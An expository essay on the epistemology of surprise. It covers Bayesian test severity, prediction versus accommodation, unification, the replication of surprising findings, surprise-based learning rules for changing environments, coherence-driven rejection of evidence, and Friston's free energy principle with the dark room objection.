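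Popper measured severity by comparing the probability of a result if the theory is true with its probability given background knowledge alone. Bayesians use nearly the same ratio to calculate how much the result raises the theory's probability, so Popper and the Bayesians largely agree about which tests are worth running. But Bayesians count passing a severe test as a reason to believe the theory, and Popper did not. Engineers rely on well-tested theories when they build bridges, and it is hard to see why they should if Popper is right, so the Bayesian account seems better here.

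Accurate instruments make tests more severe, as Horwich notes. Suppose a false theory would pass a test half the time with a crude instrument, but only 1% of the time with a precise one. If a true theory always passes, the likelihood ratio for a pass is 2 with the crude instrument and 100 with the precise one. A theory that fits the data is likewise less impressive if it could have fitted almost any data. Honing and Romeijn (2011), in *Surprise! Assessing the value of risky predictions*, propose that researchers choosing between models, such as models of music perception, should consider how surprising a model's predictions are as well as how well it fits.

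A severe test can still have an unsurprising result. A physicist who is already 99% sure of a theory will expect it to pass the precise test, so the result will have a surprisal of only 0.01 bits. The likelihood ratio is still 100, so the test is as severe as it would be for a sceptic, but a pass can raise the physicist's confidence only slightly.

### Ad hoc theories and prediction

Horwich argues in *Probability and Evidence* that it is almost wholly mistaken to explain the distrust of ad hoc theories and the preference for prediction by the greater value of surprising evidence. According to that explanation, a theory adjusted to fit known facts has not passed a real test, because a real test has a surprising result. Horwich explains what is wrong with ad hoc theories without appealing to surprise or the severity of tests, and denies that prediction has extra worth.

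Horwich's example of an ad hoc theory concerns phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning metal. The ash turned out to weigh more than the metal, so some defenders proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. On one probabilistic explanation, this proposal is unattractive because negative weight was very improbable to begin with. If a chemist had a credence of 0.5 in phlogiston and thought that, if it existed, it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of having negative weight, the adjusted theory would start at 0.0005. Even if that theory entails the extra weight, its probability would have to rise a great deal for it to become credible.

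The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) defines predictivism as the view that evidence confirms a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the evidence was already known and the theory accommodated it. Horwich rejects this view, and Bayes' rule gives him some support because it does not take into account when someone thought of the theory. Dellsén's *A Classic of Bayesian Confirmation Theory* points out that Horwich's argument about prediction relies on conditionalization, which Horwich declines to accept elsewhere in his book. This is a problem for the book's consistency, but not for someone who accepts conditionalization.

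The likelihood ratio explains an example in Barnes's *The Paradox of Predictivism* that seems to favour prediction. A psychic who has never met you makes a long, precise list of predictions about your future, and they all come true. The same list would impress nobody if the psychic had written it after the events. A list written afterwards would match the events whether or not the psychic had any powers, while a list written beforehand would probably match only if they did.

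Relativity has the same implications for clocks regardless of when Einstein thought of it. Prediction therefore seems to be a sign of good evidence rather than an extra source of support. The sign is useful to outsiders, who often cannot tell whether a theorist has tailored a theory to the data.

Accommodation raises a problem for the Bayesian formula, because an observation that people already know has a probability of 1 and so apparently cannot support any theory. Yet physicists counted it in general relativity's favour that the theory explained a drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for decades but could not explain. One response is to use the probability that the observation would have had for someone who had not heard of it. This seems roughly right, though it is not always clear what else such a person would believe.

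### Experiments, simulations and proofs

Scientists also prize surprises that no theory predicted, such as the fogged photographic plates that led Henri Becquerel to discover radioactivity. French and Murphy ask why in *The Value of Surprise in Science* (2021). They begin with Mary Morgan's (2005) contrast between results that merely surprise researchers and results that confound them. A result confounds researchers when they did not expect it and cannot explain it within the theory they are using.

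Morgan holds that experiments can confound researchers but simulations can only surprise them. Researchers can trace even unexpected simulation output back to the model they built. An experiment includes a part of the world that they do not fully control, unless they have arranged it so tightly that only one result is possible. Claus Beisbart gives the example of the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887, which looked for signs that the Earth moves through the ether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. The result undermined the belief in this motion. Anyone simulating the experiment would have had to build in an assumption about the motion, so the simulation could not have overturned that belief.

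Ludwig Wittgenstein similarly thought that someone surprised by the conclusion of a proof has not yet understood it. Einstein's derivation of E = mc² is a difficult case for this view, because the paper is only three pages long. Yet Lise Meitner, who heard him present the result in 1909, recalled many years later how overwhelmingly new and surprising it had been. Physicists already knew of some relation between mass and energy in electromagnetism. French and Murphy suggest that the surprise was that it could be derived from general principles about space and time.

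French and Murphy conclude that whether a result confounds depends on which theory we take as given. Special relativity explains E = mc², but the physics that most people believed in 1905 did not. They prefer the term "productive surprise", from Adrian Currie's *The argument from surprise* (2018). Currie holds that such surprise can come from new observations or from combining different parts of what we already know, so simulations can provide it too. Parke (2014) also denies that experiments in general can surprise us in ways that simulations cannot.

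French and Murphy's view fits well with the account of credences. Someone with fully coherent credences would be certain of every logical truth, so no proof could surprise them. Real people's credences are not fully coherent, and a surprising proof reveals a gap in their coherence. It can also change what they should believe about the world. If a physicist discovers that a theory entails something already observed, the observation turns out to be much better evidence for the theory than the physicist had realised. But Morgan is right that only contact with the world can show which observations are true.

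French and Murphy add that surprise can be a sign that a theory will be fruitful. Meitner and Otto Frisch used E = mc² to explain nuclear fission thirty years after the lecture that had surprised her. But people are less likely to remember surprising derivations that led nowhere, so famous successes like this one don't show how reliable the sign is.

### Unexpected unification

Isaac Newton's law of gravity explained Kepler's three laws of planetary motion, which had seemed unconnected. In 1840 William Whewell called this a striking and surprising coincidence that gave the theory a stamp of truth. Wayne Myrvold has argued that unification supports a theory only if the theory makes one phenomenon informative about another. In *Unification and Surprise*, Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid argue that discovering that a unified theory is possible at all can also be evidence.

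The argument has two steps. First, scientists with data from very different domains often have no reason to expect a single theory to fit all of it. If they find one that does, a good explanation is that the true theory of those domains is unified. This does not yet show that they have found the right unified theory, so the second step is to ask how many others there might be. If a serious search turns up no alternatives, the theory they found becomes more credible.

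Let t be the prior probability that the true theory is unified, and q the probability that some unified theory would fit the existing data even if the true theory were not unified. After scientists find a unified theory, the probability that the true theory is unified becomes

t / [t + (1 − t)q].

In this model the likelihood ratio is 1/q. If q is 1, finding a unified theory was no surprise and the probability stays at t, but it can rise far above t if q is small.

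Grand unified theories, which treat three of the forces of particle physics as aspects of a single force, allow an unusually exact estimate of q. The known particles fit such a theory, but only about 3.2% of the possible sets of particles would. With a prior of 0.03, this evidence alone raises the probability of grand unification to 0.49. The evidence gives less support to any particular version, because finding one version led physicists to others that fit equally well.

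Castellani and colleagues also compare the effect of surprise with the effect of simply preferring unified theories. In their invented example, there is one unified theory and nine others, and scientists give the unified theory twice the prior probability of each rival. If they knew that a unified theory would exist, finding that their theory is the unified one gives it a probability of 0.18. If q is 0.1 and they allow for a small chance of a second unified theory, the probability is 0.66.

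The same account explains why conspiracy theories gain no support from connecting many events. They are so flexible that someone could construct one for almost any set of events, so q is close to 1. Believers may be sincerely astonished at how well everything fits, but only because they do not realise how easy such theories are to make. Like the novel discussed earlier, a conspiracy theory can be highly coherent without that being a sign that it is true.

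Theories about the spread of the Indo-European languages are a more respectable example. Some researchers linked the languages to the spread of farming from Anatolia, and others to horse riding on the Eurasian steppe. Recent genetic evidence has cast doubt on both as complete explanations. Castellani and colleagues argue that researchers should have been wary from the start, because the data were loose enough that a careful person could be expected to find some unified story in them.

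The argument is convincing when there is an independent way to estimate q, as there is for the particles. Without one, we can easily judge in hindsight that successful unifications were surprising and failed ones were not. To test the account, historians would need to estimate q from what scientists knew before they learned which theories survived.

### Surprising papers and their citations

If surprising results are often good evidence, perhaps science should reward them. In *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, Shi and Evans (2023) examined about 19.9 million biomedical papers, 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents. They trained a model on earlier papers to predict which keywords papers would combine the following year and which journals they would cite together. They measured a paper's surprise as the surprisal (negative log probability)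 of its combination of keywords or journals under the model.

They counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 10% most cited of its year. Biomedical papers with the most surprising keywords were about twice as likely as a random paper to be hits, and those with the most surprising mix of cited journals were about four times as likely. Papers that were highly surprising in both ways were about five times as likely, so nearly half of them were hits. Many of the surprising successes came from researchers who published in a field far from their own. Nobel Prize-winning papers had surprising keywords but a less surprising mix of journals than average, perhaps because prize committees favour work within their own discipline.

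These are large effects, but they concern citations, and a widely cited paper can be wrong. The measure also depends on which topics a paper combines, not on what it found, so a paper about an unusual pair of topics could report the result everyone expected. Shi and Evans note that they could study only papers that had passed peer review, and they expect the link between surprise and impact to depend on how sceptically reviewers treat novel work. Their results therefore do not suggest that a surprising manuscript is likely to be good.

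Evans, Petroff and King (2026), in *Advancing science by designing for surprise*, imagine two dissertations with the same data and findings. One addresses the subfield that expected the findings, and the other an equally relevant audience that did not. They regard the second as more valuable because the scientific community will learn more from it. This is reasonable if a paper's value lies in how far it moves its readers towards the truth. But the choice of audience does not make the findings more likely to be true, and the readers who find them surprising may have good reasons for doubt. Evans and colleagues accept part of this point. They describe a surprising finding as hype if it rests on a single underpowered study, and want authors to match the emphasis on surprise to the strength of the evidence.

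Surprise may also be a sign of truth. When people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most wrongly say yes. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect most others to get it wrong, so "no" receives more votes than the crowd predicts. Choosing the answer that is more popular than predicted gives the right result. This method depends on some people knowing the answer and knowing that others do not, which is not usually the case when an experiment has an unexpected result.

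### Whether surprising results replicate

The Open Science Collaboration, in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the 97 that had originally reported a positive result, 36% produced a statistically significant result in the same direction the second time. Original findings that were rated more surprising replicated less often, with a correlation of −0.24.

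This correlation is modest, and with 97 studies its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to −0.42. The original p-value, a measure of the strength of the evidence, was a somewhat better predictor, at −0.33. The correlation with surprise may also partly reflect differences between fields, since only 25% of the social psychology findings replicated, against 50% in cognitive psychology, and social psychologists may have published more surprising results. Failures to replicate are also common well beyond psychology. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues more recently tested claims from 164 papers in 54 journals and replicated about 49%, weighted by paper (*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*).

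A simple calculation gives reason to expect surprising findings to replicate less often. Suppose a study detects a real effect 80% of the time (its power) and reports an effect 5% of the time when there is none (its error rate). The table shows what happens when researchers test 1,000 hypotheses.

| Prior probability of each hypothesis | Correct positive results | False positive results | Share of positive results that are correct |
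|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 0.01 | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |

The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.05, or 16, in every row. A positive result multiplies the probability of the hypothesis by about 14 when the prior is 0.01, by 6.4 when it is 0.1, and by 1.9 when it is 0.5. The result is most surprising at the lowest prior, where it raises the probability by the largest factor but still leaves the hypothesis least likely to be true. Surprising evidence can therefore confirm a hypothesis strongly even though surprising findings are often false, because the strength of confirmation depends on how much the probability changes, not on its final value.

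Real studies are often worse than this. Replication Index, a blog about replication, cites Simmons and colleagues, who showed in 2011 that common but questionable statistical practices raise the error rate above 50% in some scenarios. At an error rate of 50%, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.6. A positive result would then be correct 15% of the time at a prior of 0.1, and 1.6% of the time at a prior of 0.01.

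Rewarding surprise makes the problem worse if it draws researchers towards improbable hypotheses without requiring better evidence. According to the University of Virginia's *Massive Collaboration Testing Reproducibility of Psychology Studies Publishes Findings*, Brian Nosek and the other researchers behind the 2015 project argued that novel and surprising findings are easier to publish than checks of existing ones. Editors at the journal *Psychological Science* later named a surprising finding as one of three warning signs, along with low statistical power and a p-value just below 0.05. *Binge eating among older women*, which cites their advice, reports that they considered any one of these signs reason enough to attempt a replication.

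Replication is especially useful for surprising claims. If a hypothesis has a prior of 0.01, one positive result from the better kind of study raises its probability to 0.14. A second, independent positive result raises it to 0.72, and a third to 0.98. For a hypothesis that began at 0.5, the second result adds only about 5 percentage points. To reward surprise without publishing many errors, a journal could publish surprising findings together with an independent replication, and require less evidence for findings that most people expected.

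## How far a surprising observation should change beliefs

Conditionalization already determines how far a surprising observation should change someone's beliefs, without a separate measure of surprise. The change depends on how probable the observation is under each hypothesis. This is why, in the earlier example, ten heads overturned the person's belief that the coin was fair, while the less probable mixed sequence confirmed it.

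This works as long as one of the person's hypotheses is true. The person assumed that the coin would stay the same, that it was either fair or two-headed, and that they would read each toss correctly. But somebody might swap the coin, the coin might be bent, or the person might misread a toss. More generally, the world may have changed, the model may be wrong, or the source may be faulty.

The standard measures of surprise do not always reveal such a failure. After a single tail, the person is certain that the coin is fair. Suppose somebody then swaps it for a two-headed coin. Each head will have a surprisal of 1 bit, like any toss of a fair coin, and a Bayesian surprise of 0, because no observation can change a credence of 0. An ideal reasoner would have allowed for swapped coins from the start. Real reasoners can't allow for everything, so they need some way to notice that their model has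 stopped working.

### When the world may have changed

Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*, imagine a friend who crosses a river every day to get from her office to a coffee shop. Her arrival time varies with traffic and workload, but its average is stable until a new bridge opens and she starts to arrive earlier. In their model, such a change has a fixed probability p at each step. If it happens, the average takes a new value unrelated to the old one.

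A change makes everything the agent has learned about the old average irrelevant. Bayes Factor surprise, S, which divides an observation's probability under the agent's initial beliefs by its probability under the current ones, is therefore also the likelihood ratio for "there has just been a change" against "there has not". If the odds of a change were m = p/(1 − p) before the observation, they are mS afterwards, and so

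probability that a change has just happened = mS / (1 + mS).

This probability serves as a learning weight, w:

new belief = (1 − w) × (current belief, updated on the observation) + w × (initial belief, updated on the observation).

The first part adds the observation to what the agent already knew, and the second starts from scratch. Liakoni and colleagues prove that, in their model, this is exactly what conditionalization requires, so an agent that applies Bayes' rule while allowing for changes is already using surprise.

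| Bayes Factor surprise | Weight if p = 0.1% | Weight if p = 5% | Weight if p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

When S is 1, the weight is the prior probability of a change. With a 5% chance of change, an S of 100 raises the weight to 0.84, so the agent mostly starts again. If changes are very rare, the same S gives a weight of only 0.09. How far the agent should revise its beliefs therefore depends on both how surprising the observation was and how often the world changes.

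Bayes Factor surprise can also be expressed in bits. The logarithm of S is the surprisal of the observation under current beliefs minus its surprisal under the initial ones, so an S of 100 is a difference of 6.6 bits. Modirshanechi and colleagues point out that the initial beliefs affect surprisal and Bayes Factor surprise in opposite ways. Suppose two observations are equally improbable on current beliefs, but one was more probable on the initial beliefs. For someone who allows for changes, that one has lower surprisal and higher Bayes Factor surprise, because a change could more easily have produced it.

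Suppose a lasting change in when the friend arrives happens once in 200 days, and someone initially thought her equally likely to arrive at any minute between 5 and 6 o'clock. They have since learned that she usually comes at about 5:40, and now give 5:15 a probability of only 0.0005. If she arrives at 5:15, S is (1/60)/0.0005, or about 33, and the probability of a change rises from 0.005 to 0.14, so the early arrival is probably still a fluke. Now suppose she arrives at 5:15 again the next day, and a person relying only on the first early arrival would have given this a probability of 0.08. The probability of a change then rises to about 0.96.

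Applying the rule exactly takes a lot of computation, because the last change could have happened at any earlier step and the agent has to keep a separate belief for each possibility. Liakoni and colleagues therefore designed three approximations that need only a fixed amount of memory. In simulations where agents estimated a changing average, one of these approximations, which tracked 20 possible histories, came very close to the exact calculation. A simpler method that always discounts old observations at the same rate could not do well both just after a change and during long stable periods.

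People seem to use part of this reasoning. Modirshanechi and colleagues cite experiments by Nassar and others in which participants ignored the possibility of a change when predicting the next observation, but allowed for it when updating their beliefs afterwards.

### Learning without knowing the rate of change

An agent often doesn't know how frequently the world changes. *Balancing New Against Old Information* (Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner, 2016) proposes a rule that doesn't require this information. The rule uses Confidence Corrected surprise, which is high when an observation clashes with a firmly held belief. The agent adopts the belief that would make the same observation least surprising if it recurred, subject to a limit on how far the new belief may diverge from the old one. This limit is looser for more surprising observations. Without it, the agent would discard everything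 it knew and believe only the latest observation.

The resulting rule resembles Bayes' rule with exponents added:

new credence in H is proportional to P(E | H)^g × P(H)^(1 − g).

In Bayes' rule both exponents are 1. Here g lies between 0, which leaves the old belief unchanged, and 1, which discards it. When the agent is estimating an average, g is also the share of the distance that the estimate moves towards the new observation. It depends on C, which is half the squared distance between the observation and the estimate, measured in standard deviations, and on k, the agent's general readiness to change its mind:

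g = √[kC / (1 + kC)].

If k is 0.1, an observation one standard deviation from the estimate moves the estimate 22% of the way towards the observation, and an observation four standard deviations away moves it 67% of the way. An agent that assumes the average never changes, and averages its observations, moves its estimate 1% of the way towards the hundredth observation, however far away that is.

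Faraji and colleagues tested how well the rule tracked an average that jumped without warning about once every 15 steps. The rule was more accurate than any fixed learning rate. It did slightly worse than an approximate Bayesian method that knew how often changes happened, but the difference was significant only when changes were very rare.

They also tested the surprise rule in a maze of 16 rooms whose layout occasionally switched between two versions. An agent that applied Bayes' rule on the assumption of a single layout grew steadily more certain, however surprising its observations were, and learned an average of the two layouts that matched neither. An agent using the surprise rule adapted after each switch. A third agent, whose model allowed for two layouts, took about ten times as long to reach the same accuracy but did better in the end. The surprise rule therefore seems most useful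 when an agent has a poor model and little time to improve it.

The rule's main drawback is that the agent's beliefs never fully settle. Liakoni and colleagues found that the agent made small errors just after a change but larger ones later, because the rule stops beliefs from narrowing beyond a certain point. Faraji and colleagues regard this remaining uncertainty as an advantage because it lets the agent detect a change even after a long quiet period, though it helps only if a change comes.

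Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, make a related criticism of Bayesian surprise. As data accumulate, each new observation moves beliefs less, so the agent may overlook a rare but important anomaly. They mention Samuel Ting's discovery of the J particle, which lived unusually long for a particle of its class. The discovery would barely have changed a general estimate of particle lifetimes.

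This criticism is only partly right. After 10,000 tosses of an unchanging coin, one more toss should hardly affect anyone's estimate of its bias, so Bayesian surprise should fade as the tosses accumulate. The particle example is a problem for a model with only one hypothesis about how lifetimes vary. The same data could have produced a large Bayesian surprise for a physicist who gave some credence to a new kind of particle.

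Wang and colleagues propose to track whether an agent is still learning. Their measure uses mutual information, in this case how much the inputs to a system reveal about its outputs:

mutual information surprise = estimate after n + m observations − estimate after the first n.

They calculate the range in which this difference should fall if the relationship between inputs and outputs is as close as before. A result below the range suggests that the agent is collecting redundant data or that its data have become noisier. A result above it suggests less noise, a discovery, or exploration so rapid that the agent has not checked what it found. In one test, the output was the remainder when the input was divided by 10. The result fell below the range for an agent that observed the same input a hundred times and for one that received random outputs. It rose above the range for an agent that reached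 a region where the outputs followed a different rule.

The policy never reacts to a single observation, because one observation cannot show whether it is informative or mistaken. If the relationship between inputs and outputs seems to have changed, the agent keeps one model for the older data and another for the newer, then drops whichever first shows signs of another change. On a simulated pollution map that gained a new source every 50 steps, this policy reduced the average error of four sampling methods by 24% to 76%.

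The same test included a policy of discarding old data whenever total surprisal passed a threshold. This policy did much worse than doing nothing, raising the error of one method from 2.0 to 75.6. But the threshold was so low that four tosses of a coin known to be fair would exceed it. The result shows that treating ordinary randomness as a sign of change can be harmful, and is not a fair test of more careful methods based on surprisal.

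### When every hypothesis is wrong

Allowing for change does not help an agent who has never considered the true hypothesis. Suppose the person who thinks a coin is either fair or two-headed tosses it 100 times and gets 75 heads. After the first tail, their surprisal is 1 bit per toss, as they expected, because every sequence of 100 tosses is equally likely with a fair coin.

If someone sees 75 heads in 100 tosses and considers a bent coin that lands heads 75% of the time, they can work out that it makes the sequence about 480,000 times as probable as a fair coin does. If they don't think of a bent coin, they can ask how often a fair coin would land heads at least 75 times in 100 tosses, which is about once in 3.5 million sets of 100. This check is similar to Schlesinger's suggestion that surprising events are improbable in kind. It doesn't show what is wrong with their model, but it is a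 good reason to look for another one.

People can also misread their surprise by treating something that is merely hard to understand as implausible, as *Learning From Surprise* points out. The article recommends considering alternative outcomes before learning what happened. Someone who has considered only one outcome may not realise how many others their beliefs would have explained equally well.

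A person who accepts that some of their beliefs are false has to decide which to give up. A long tradition in logic advises making the smallest change that accommodates the new information. Haret (2021), in *Surprise Minimization Revision Operators*, interprets this as minimising surprise. The size of a change is the number of basic claims on which two descriptions of the world differ.

In one of his examples, five countries have emissions targets. Someone believes that either none of them will meet its target or exactly the first four will. They then learn that the outcome will be one of these two or a third, in which only the first, second and fifth countries succeed. Under the usual rule, they keep their original belief because the new information is compatible with it. A more cautious rule minimises the greatest possible surprise. The two original outcomes differ from each other on four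 countries, but the third differs from each of them on only three, so the cautious rule selects the third.

Information that does not contradict a person's beliefs seems a strange reason to adopt a belief they had ruled out. The cautious rule may be a sensible way to prepare for several outcomes, but it is harder to defend as a way to decide what is true. Counting claims also leaves out how strong the evidence for each one is.

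Both rules also assume that the new information comes from a trustworthy source. A person who follows them must accept it and change only their old beliefs, even when the new information is more doubtful than any of those beliefs.

### When the source may be faulty

*Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, by Trpin and Justin, contrasts two cases in which scientists distrusted results that did not fit what they believed. In 2011, researchers on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos had travelled from CERN to the Gran Sasso Laboratory in Italy faster than light. The statistical evidence was well above the usual threshold for a discovery, but many physicists suspected a mistake because the result conflicted so sharply with relativity. Investigators later found a faulty fibre-optic connection, and the corrected measurements agreed with relativity.

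It may look as if the physicists put coherence ahead of evidence, but conditionalization can lead to the same doubt. Suppose, for illustration, that a physicist had a prior of one in a million that neutrinos can outrun light, and thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault that would produce such a result. If the result was certain to appear if the claim was true, the posterior is

0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.999999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.001.

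The result makes the claim a thousand times more probable, but it leaves the physicist 99.9% sure that the equipment is faulty. Collecting more data with the same equipment would hardly help, because the same fault would affect all of it. High statistical significance rules out chance as the explanation, but not an equipment fault such as a bad cable. Inspecting the equipment and repeating the experiment elsewhere are more useful, as the table shows using the same invented numbers.

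| Evidence | Credence that neutrinos outran light |
|---|---|
| None | 0.000001 |
| One experiment | 0.001 |
| One experiment, and an inspection that would detect 90% of faults finds none | 0.01 |
| Two independent experiments | 0.5 |
| Three independent experiments | 0.999 |

The physicist learned that the experiment produced a certain reading and conditionalizes on that, so they are not rejecting any evidence. Someone who instead conditionalized on "neutrinos outran light" would immediately become certain of it.

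Distrust of surprising results can delay the correction of an error. In 1913 Robert Millikan published a value for the charge of the electron that was slightly off because he had used an incorrect figure for the viscosity of air. Later experiments often gave better values, but physicists tended to play down or dismiss results that differed from Millikan's, and they took decades to reach the correct figure.

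In both cases scientists trusted an established belief over a new measurement. But relativity had passed many different tests, while confidence in Millikan's value relied heavily on the authority of one experiment. Later measurements also kept disagreeing with Millikan's value, a pattern that is easy to miss if people dismiss each result separately.

Suppose a physicist is 99% sure of Millikan's value for the electron's charge, and each later measurement is three times as probable if the true charge is higher than if Millikan was right. The first measurement raises the credence in a higher charge only from 0.01 to 0.03, so it is reasonable to remain unconvinced. But four such measurements, if they are independent, raise it to 0.45, and six raise it to 0.88. It is a mistake to discard each measurement because it is probably wrong, since the credence would then stay at 0.01 however many measurements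 there were.

### Agents that reject incoherent evidence

Trpin and Justin simulated agents on a computer to find out when rejecting evidence that lowers coherence makes beliefs more accurate. Their simplest world has four features: whether it is cloudy, whether it is raining, whether a sprinkler is on and whether the grass is wet. The agents know which features influence which others, but have to learn the probabilities. They begin with estimates that are off by up to a set amount, between 0.05 and 0.4.

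The simulation lasts 50 rounds. In each round, an agent observes 100 samples of the world and works out which probabilities would fit the data best. Ordinary agents always accept the new probabilities. Coherence agents identify the most probable state of the world, such as "cloudy, raining, sprinkler off, grass wet", under the old probabilities and under the new ones. They then compare how coherent the two states are, using one of the probabilistic measures described earlier. If coherence would fall, they keep their old probabilities.

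The data contain one of two kinds of error. With random noise, between 5% and 30% of recorded values flip from true to false or the reverse. With bias, each sample has a 5% to 30% chance of coming from a different world with altered probabilities. Trpin and Justin compare this bias to a sprinkler factory that understates how often rain makes grass wet. They ran each combination of settings 30 times and measured how far the agents' final beliefs diverged from the truth, where 0 is perfect. The table shows how much better or worse the coherence agents did than the ordinary ones.

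| Type of error | Data affected | Initial estimates within 0.05 | Initial estimates within 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 30% | 0.59 better | 0.12 better |
| Random noise | 15% | 0.24 better | 0.05 worse |
| Random noise | 5% | 0.02 better | 0.08 worse |
| Bias | 30% | No difference | 0.08 worse |
| Bias | 15% | 0.01 worse | 0.10 worse |
| Bias | 5% | 0.02 worse | 0.08 worse |

Rejecting evidence helped most when random noise was high and the agents already had nearly correct beliefs. Under bias, it made beliefs less accurate in 47 of the 48 combinations, by up to 0.14, and made no difference in the other. The pattern was similar after 500 rounds and in a more complex world with eight features, where the effects were larger, ranging from a gain of 1.43 under noise to a loss of 0.51 under bias. When agents received only 20 samples a round, the largest gain in the simpler world fell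 from 0.59 to 0.38.

Rejecting incoherent evidence helps under noise because the noise distorts the observed frequencies. If something happens 90% of the time and 30% of the records are flipped, the records will show it happening 66% of the time. Ordinary agents take the records at face value, so more data only make them surer of the wrong figure. An agent that started close to 90% does better by ignoring the records. An agent that knew the error rate could do better still by working backwards from 66% to 90%, so rejecting incoherent evidence is a crude substitute for modelling the errors.

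It is less clear why the coherence agents did so badly under bias. Trpin and Justin found that these agents sometimes accepted misleading evidence and rejected reliable evidence. In one example, the ordinary agent moved steadily towards the truth while the coherence agent moved away from it. One might have expected the coherence agents to reject biased data, because the most probable state was the same in the biased world as in the real one but less coherent.

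To know whether to reject incoherent evidence, an agent in the simulation would need to know how accurate its beliefs already are and what kind of errors to expect, but it cannot know either. Trpin and Justin conclude that coherence has no epistemic authority of its own and is at best a rule of thumb for some situations. They also consider whether their agents violate the principle of total evidence, and suggest that the agents may instead be deciding what counts as evidence. That reading is possible, but an agent that conditionalizes on having received a report does not need to decide what counts as evidence.

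The simulation also leaves out the most useful thing the OPERA physicists did, which was to look for the fault rather than simply reject the result. The coherence agents never investigate, and they can't reconsider a batch of data once they have rejected it. ECHO, a model of explanatory reasoning that Paul Thagard published in 1989, is more flexible in one respect, because it gives evidence priority at first but can later set it aside if the only hypotheses it fits lose support. An agent that could also bring back rejected evidence would be better able to escape an error like Millikan's.

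### Treating confusion as a clue

Yudkowsky gives advice for cases in which nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio. Someone in an online chatroom reported that a friend had sudden chest pains, and that paramedics had come, said it was nothing and left. This puzzled Yudkowsky, who had read that ambulance crews must take such patients to hospital. But doctors had often been calm about symptoms that alarmed Yudkowsky, and had always been right, so Yudkowsky replied that it must be nothing. The friend turned out to have made the story up.

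Yudkowsky concluded that the feeling of a forced explanation is a sign that either one's model or the story is false. A person who can explain any story equally well learns nothing from being able to explain a particular one. On this view, someone with good beliefs should be more confused by fiction than by reality.

The advice is useful, but it omits the possibility that the model and the story are both true. A good model allows for rare events, and paramedics do make mistakes. Suppose that 1% of such stories are invented, that paramedics leave the patient in one invented story in ten, and that they do so in one real case in 1,000. The story is then about equally likely to be true or invented. People may also remember ignoring a doubt that proved right better than they remember doubts that proved wrong, so a few striking examples do not show how reliable the feeling is.

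Confusion is a better reason to check a surprising report than to disbelieve it, and different checks can separate the possible causes. If a second, independent source does not confirm the report, the first source was probably wrong. If it does, older records may help show whether the world has changed or the model was always wrong. A change in the world is more likely if those records still fit the model well, while discrepancies that nobody noticed at the time suggest that the model was probably wrong all along.

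Some decisions must be made before these checks can be done, or would be the same whatever the checks showed. The best reply to the story in the chatroom was that a friend with worsening chest pains should go to hospital, whether or not the story was true.

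## Agents built to minimise surprise

Someone who finds a room surprisingly cold can revise their beliefs about the room or turn on the heating. Turning on the heating also prevents further surprises, by changing what they will observe. The British neuroscientist Karl Friston built a general theory of living things on this idea, and engineers have since tried it in artificial agents.

### The free energy principle

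Living things survive only in a narrow range of states. A person's body temperature stays near 37 °C even when the air is much colder, and a fish spends its life in water. If a model gives each observation the probability it has for a healthy creature of a certain kind, then a creature of that kind that stays alive mostly makes observations with low surprisal under the model. *Waking and dreaming consciousness* connects this with physics by describing creatures that keep their average surprisal, or entropy, low as resisting the general tendency towards disorder.

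Friston's free energy principle holds that living things minimise surprise by minimising a related quantity, free energy. A creature's "model" need not be anything it thinks about. In a dialogue published in 2012, Thornton, Friston and Clark include the creature's body and the layout of its brain in the model, along with what it has learned.

To calculate surprisal directly, a creature would have to add up the probability of its observation under every possible cause, and there are usually far too many. Free energy avoids this problem. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* sets out two equivalent formulas for it:

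free energy = divergence of the creature's beliefs from the correct posterior + surprisal of the observation

free energy = divergence of the creature's beliefs from its prior + average surprisal of the observation given each cause, weighted by those beliefs.

A divergence is never negative, so the first formula shows that free energy is never lower than surprisal. The two are equal when the creature believes exactly what conditionalization requires. The second formula contains only quantities the creature can access, so the creature can use free energy as a stand-in for surprisal.

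Suppose a lizard's model gives a probability of 0.8 to being in the sun and 0.2 to being in the shade. The lizard feels warm 90% of the time in the sun and 20% of the time in the shade, so the model's probability of feeling cold is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24. If the lizard then feels cold, the correct posterior for being in the sun is 0.08/0.24, or 1/3.

| | Divergence from the correct posterior | Surprisal | Free energy |
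|---|---|---|---|
| Feels cold, still 80% sure that it is in the sun | 0.66 bits | 2.06 bits | 2.72 bits |
| Feels cold, updates its belief | 0 | 2.06 bits | 2.06 bits |
| Moves, feels warm, updates its belief | 0 | 0.40 bits | 0.40 bits |

Perception lowers free energy by bringing beliefs closer to the correct posterior, but it cannot change the surprisal of a sensation that has already occurred. Action can lower the surprisal of the next sensation. This account of perception is ordinary Bayesian updating, or an approximation to it. As Friston remarks in the dialogue, the principle adds that action should minimise free energy too.

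### The dark room objection

Critics have long objected that this theory predicts absurd behaviour. The argument has three premises:

1. A creature's only basic aim is to minimise surprise.
2. In a dark, silent room nothing changes, so anyone who stays there can predict every observation.
3. Creatures can usually find or make such a place.

It follows that they should go there and stay. But people find long spells in such rooms unbearable, and many animals play and explore.

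Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), reject the reply that hunger would drive such agents out of a dark room, because hunger there is highly predictable. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who imagines forecasting it: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". If creatures avoid states only because those states are surprising, a predictable death gives them no reason to leave.

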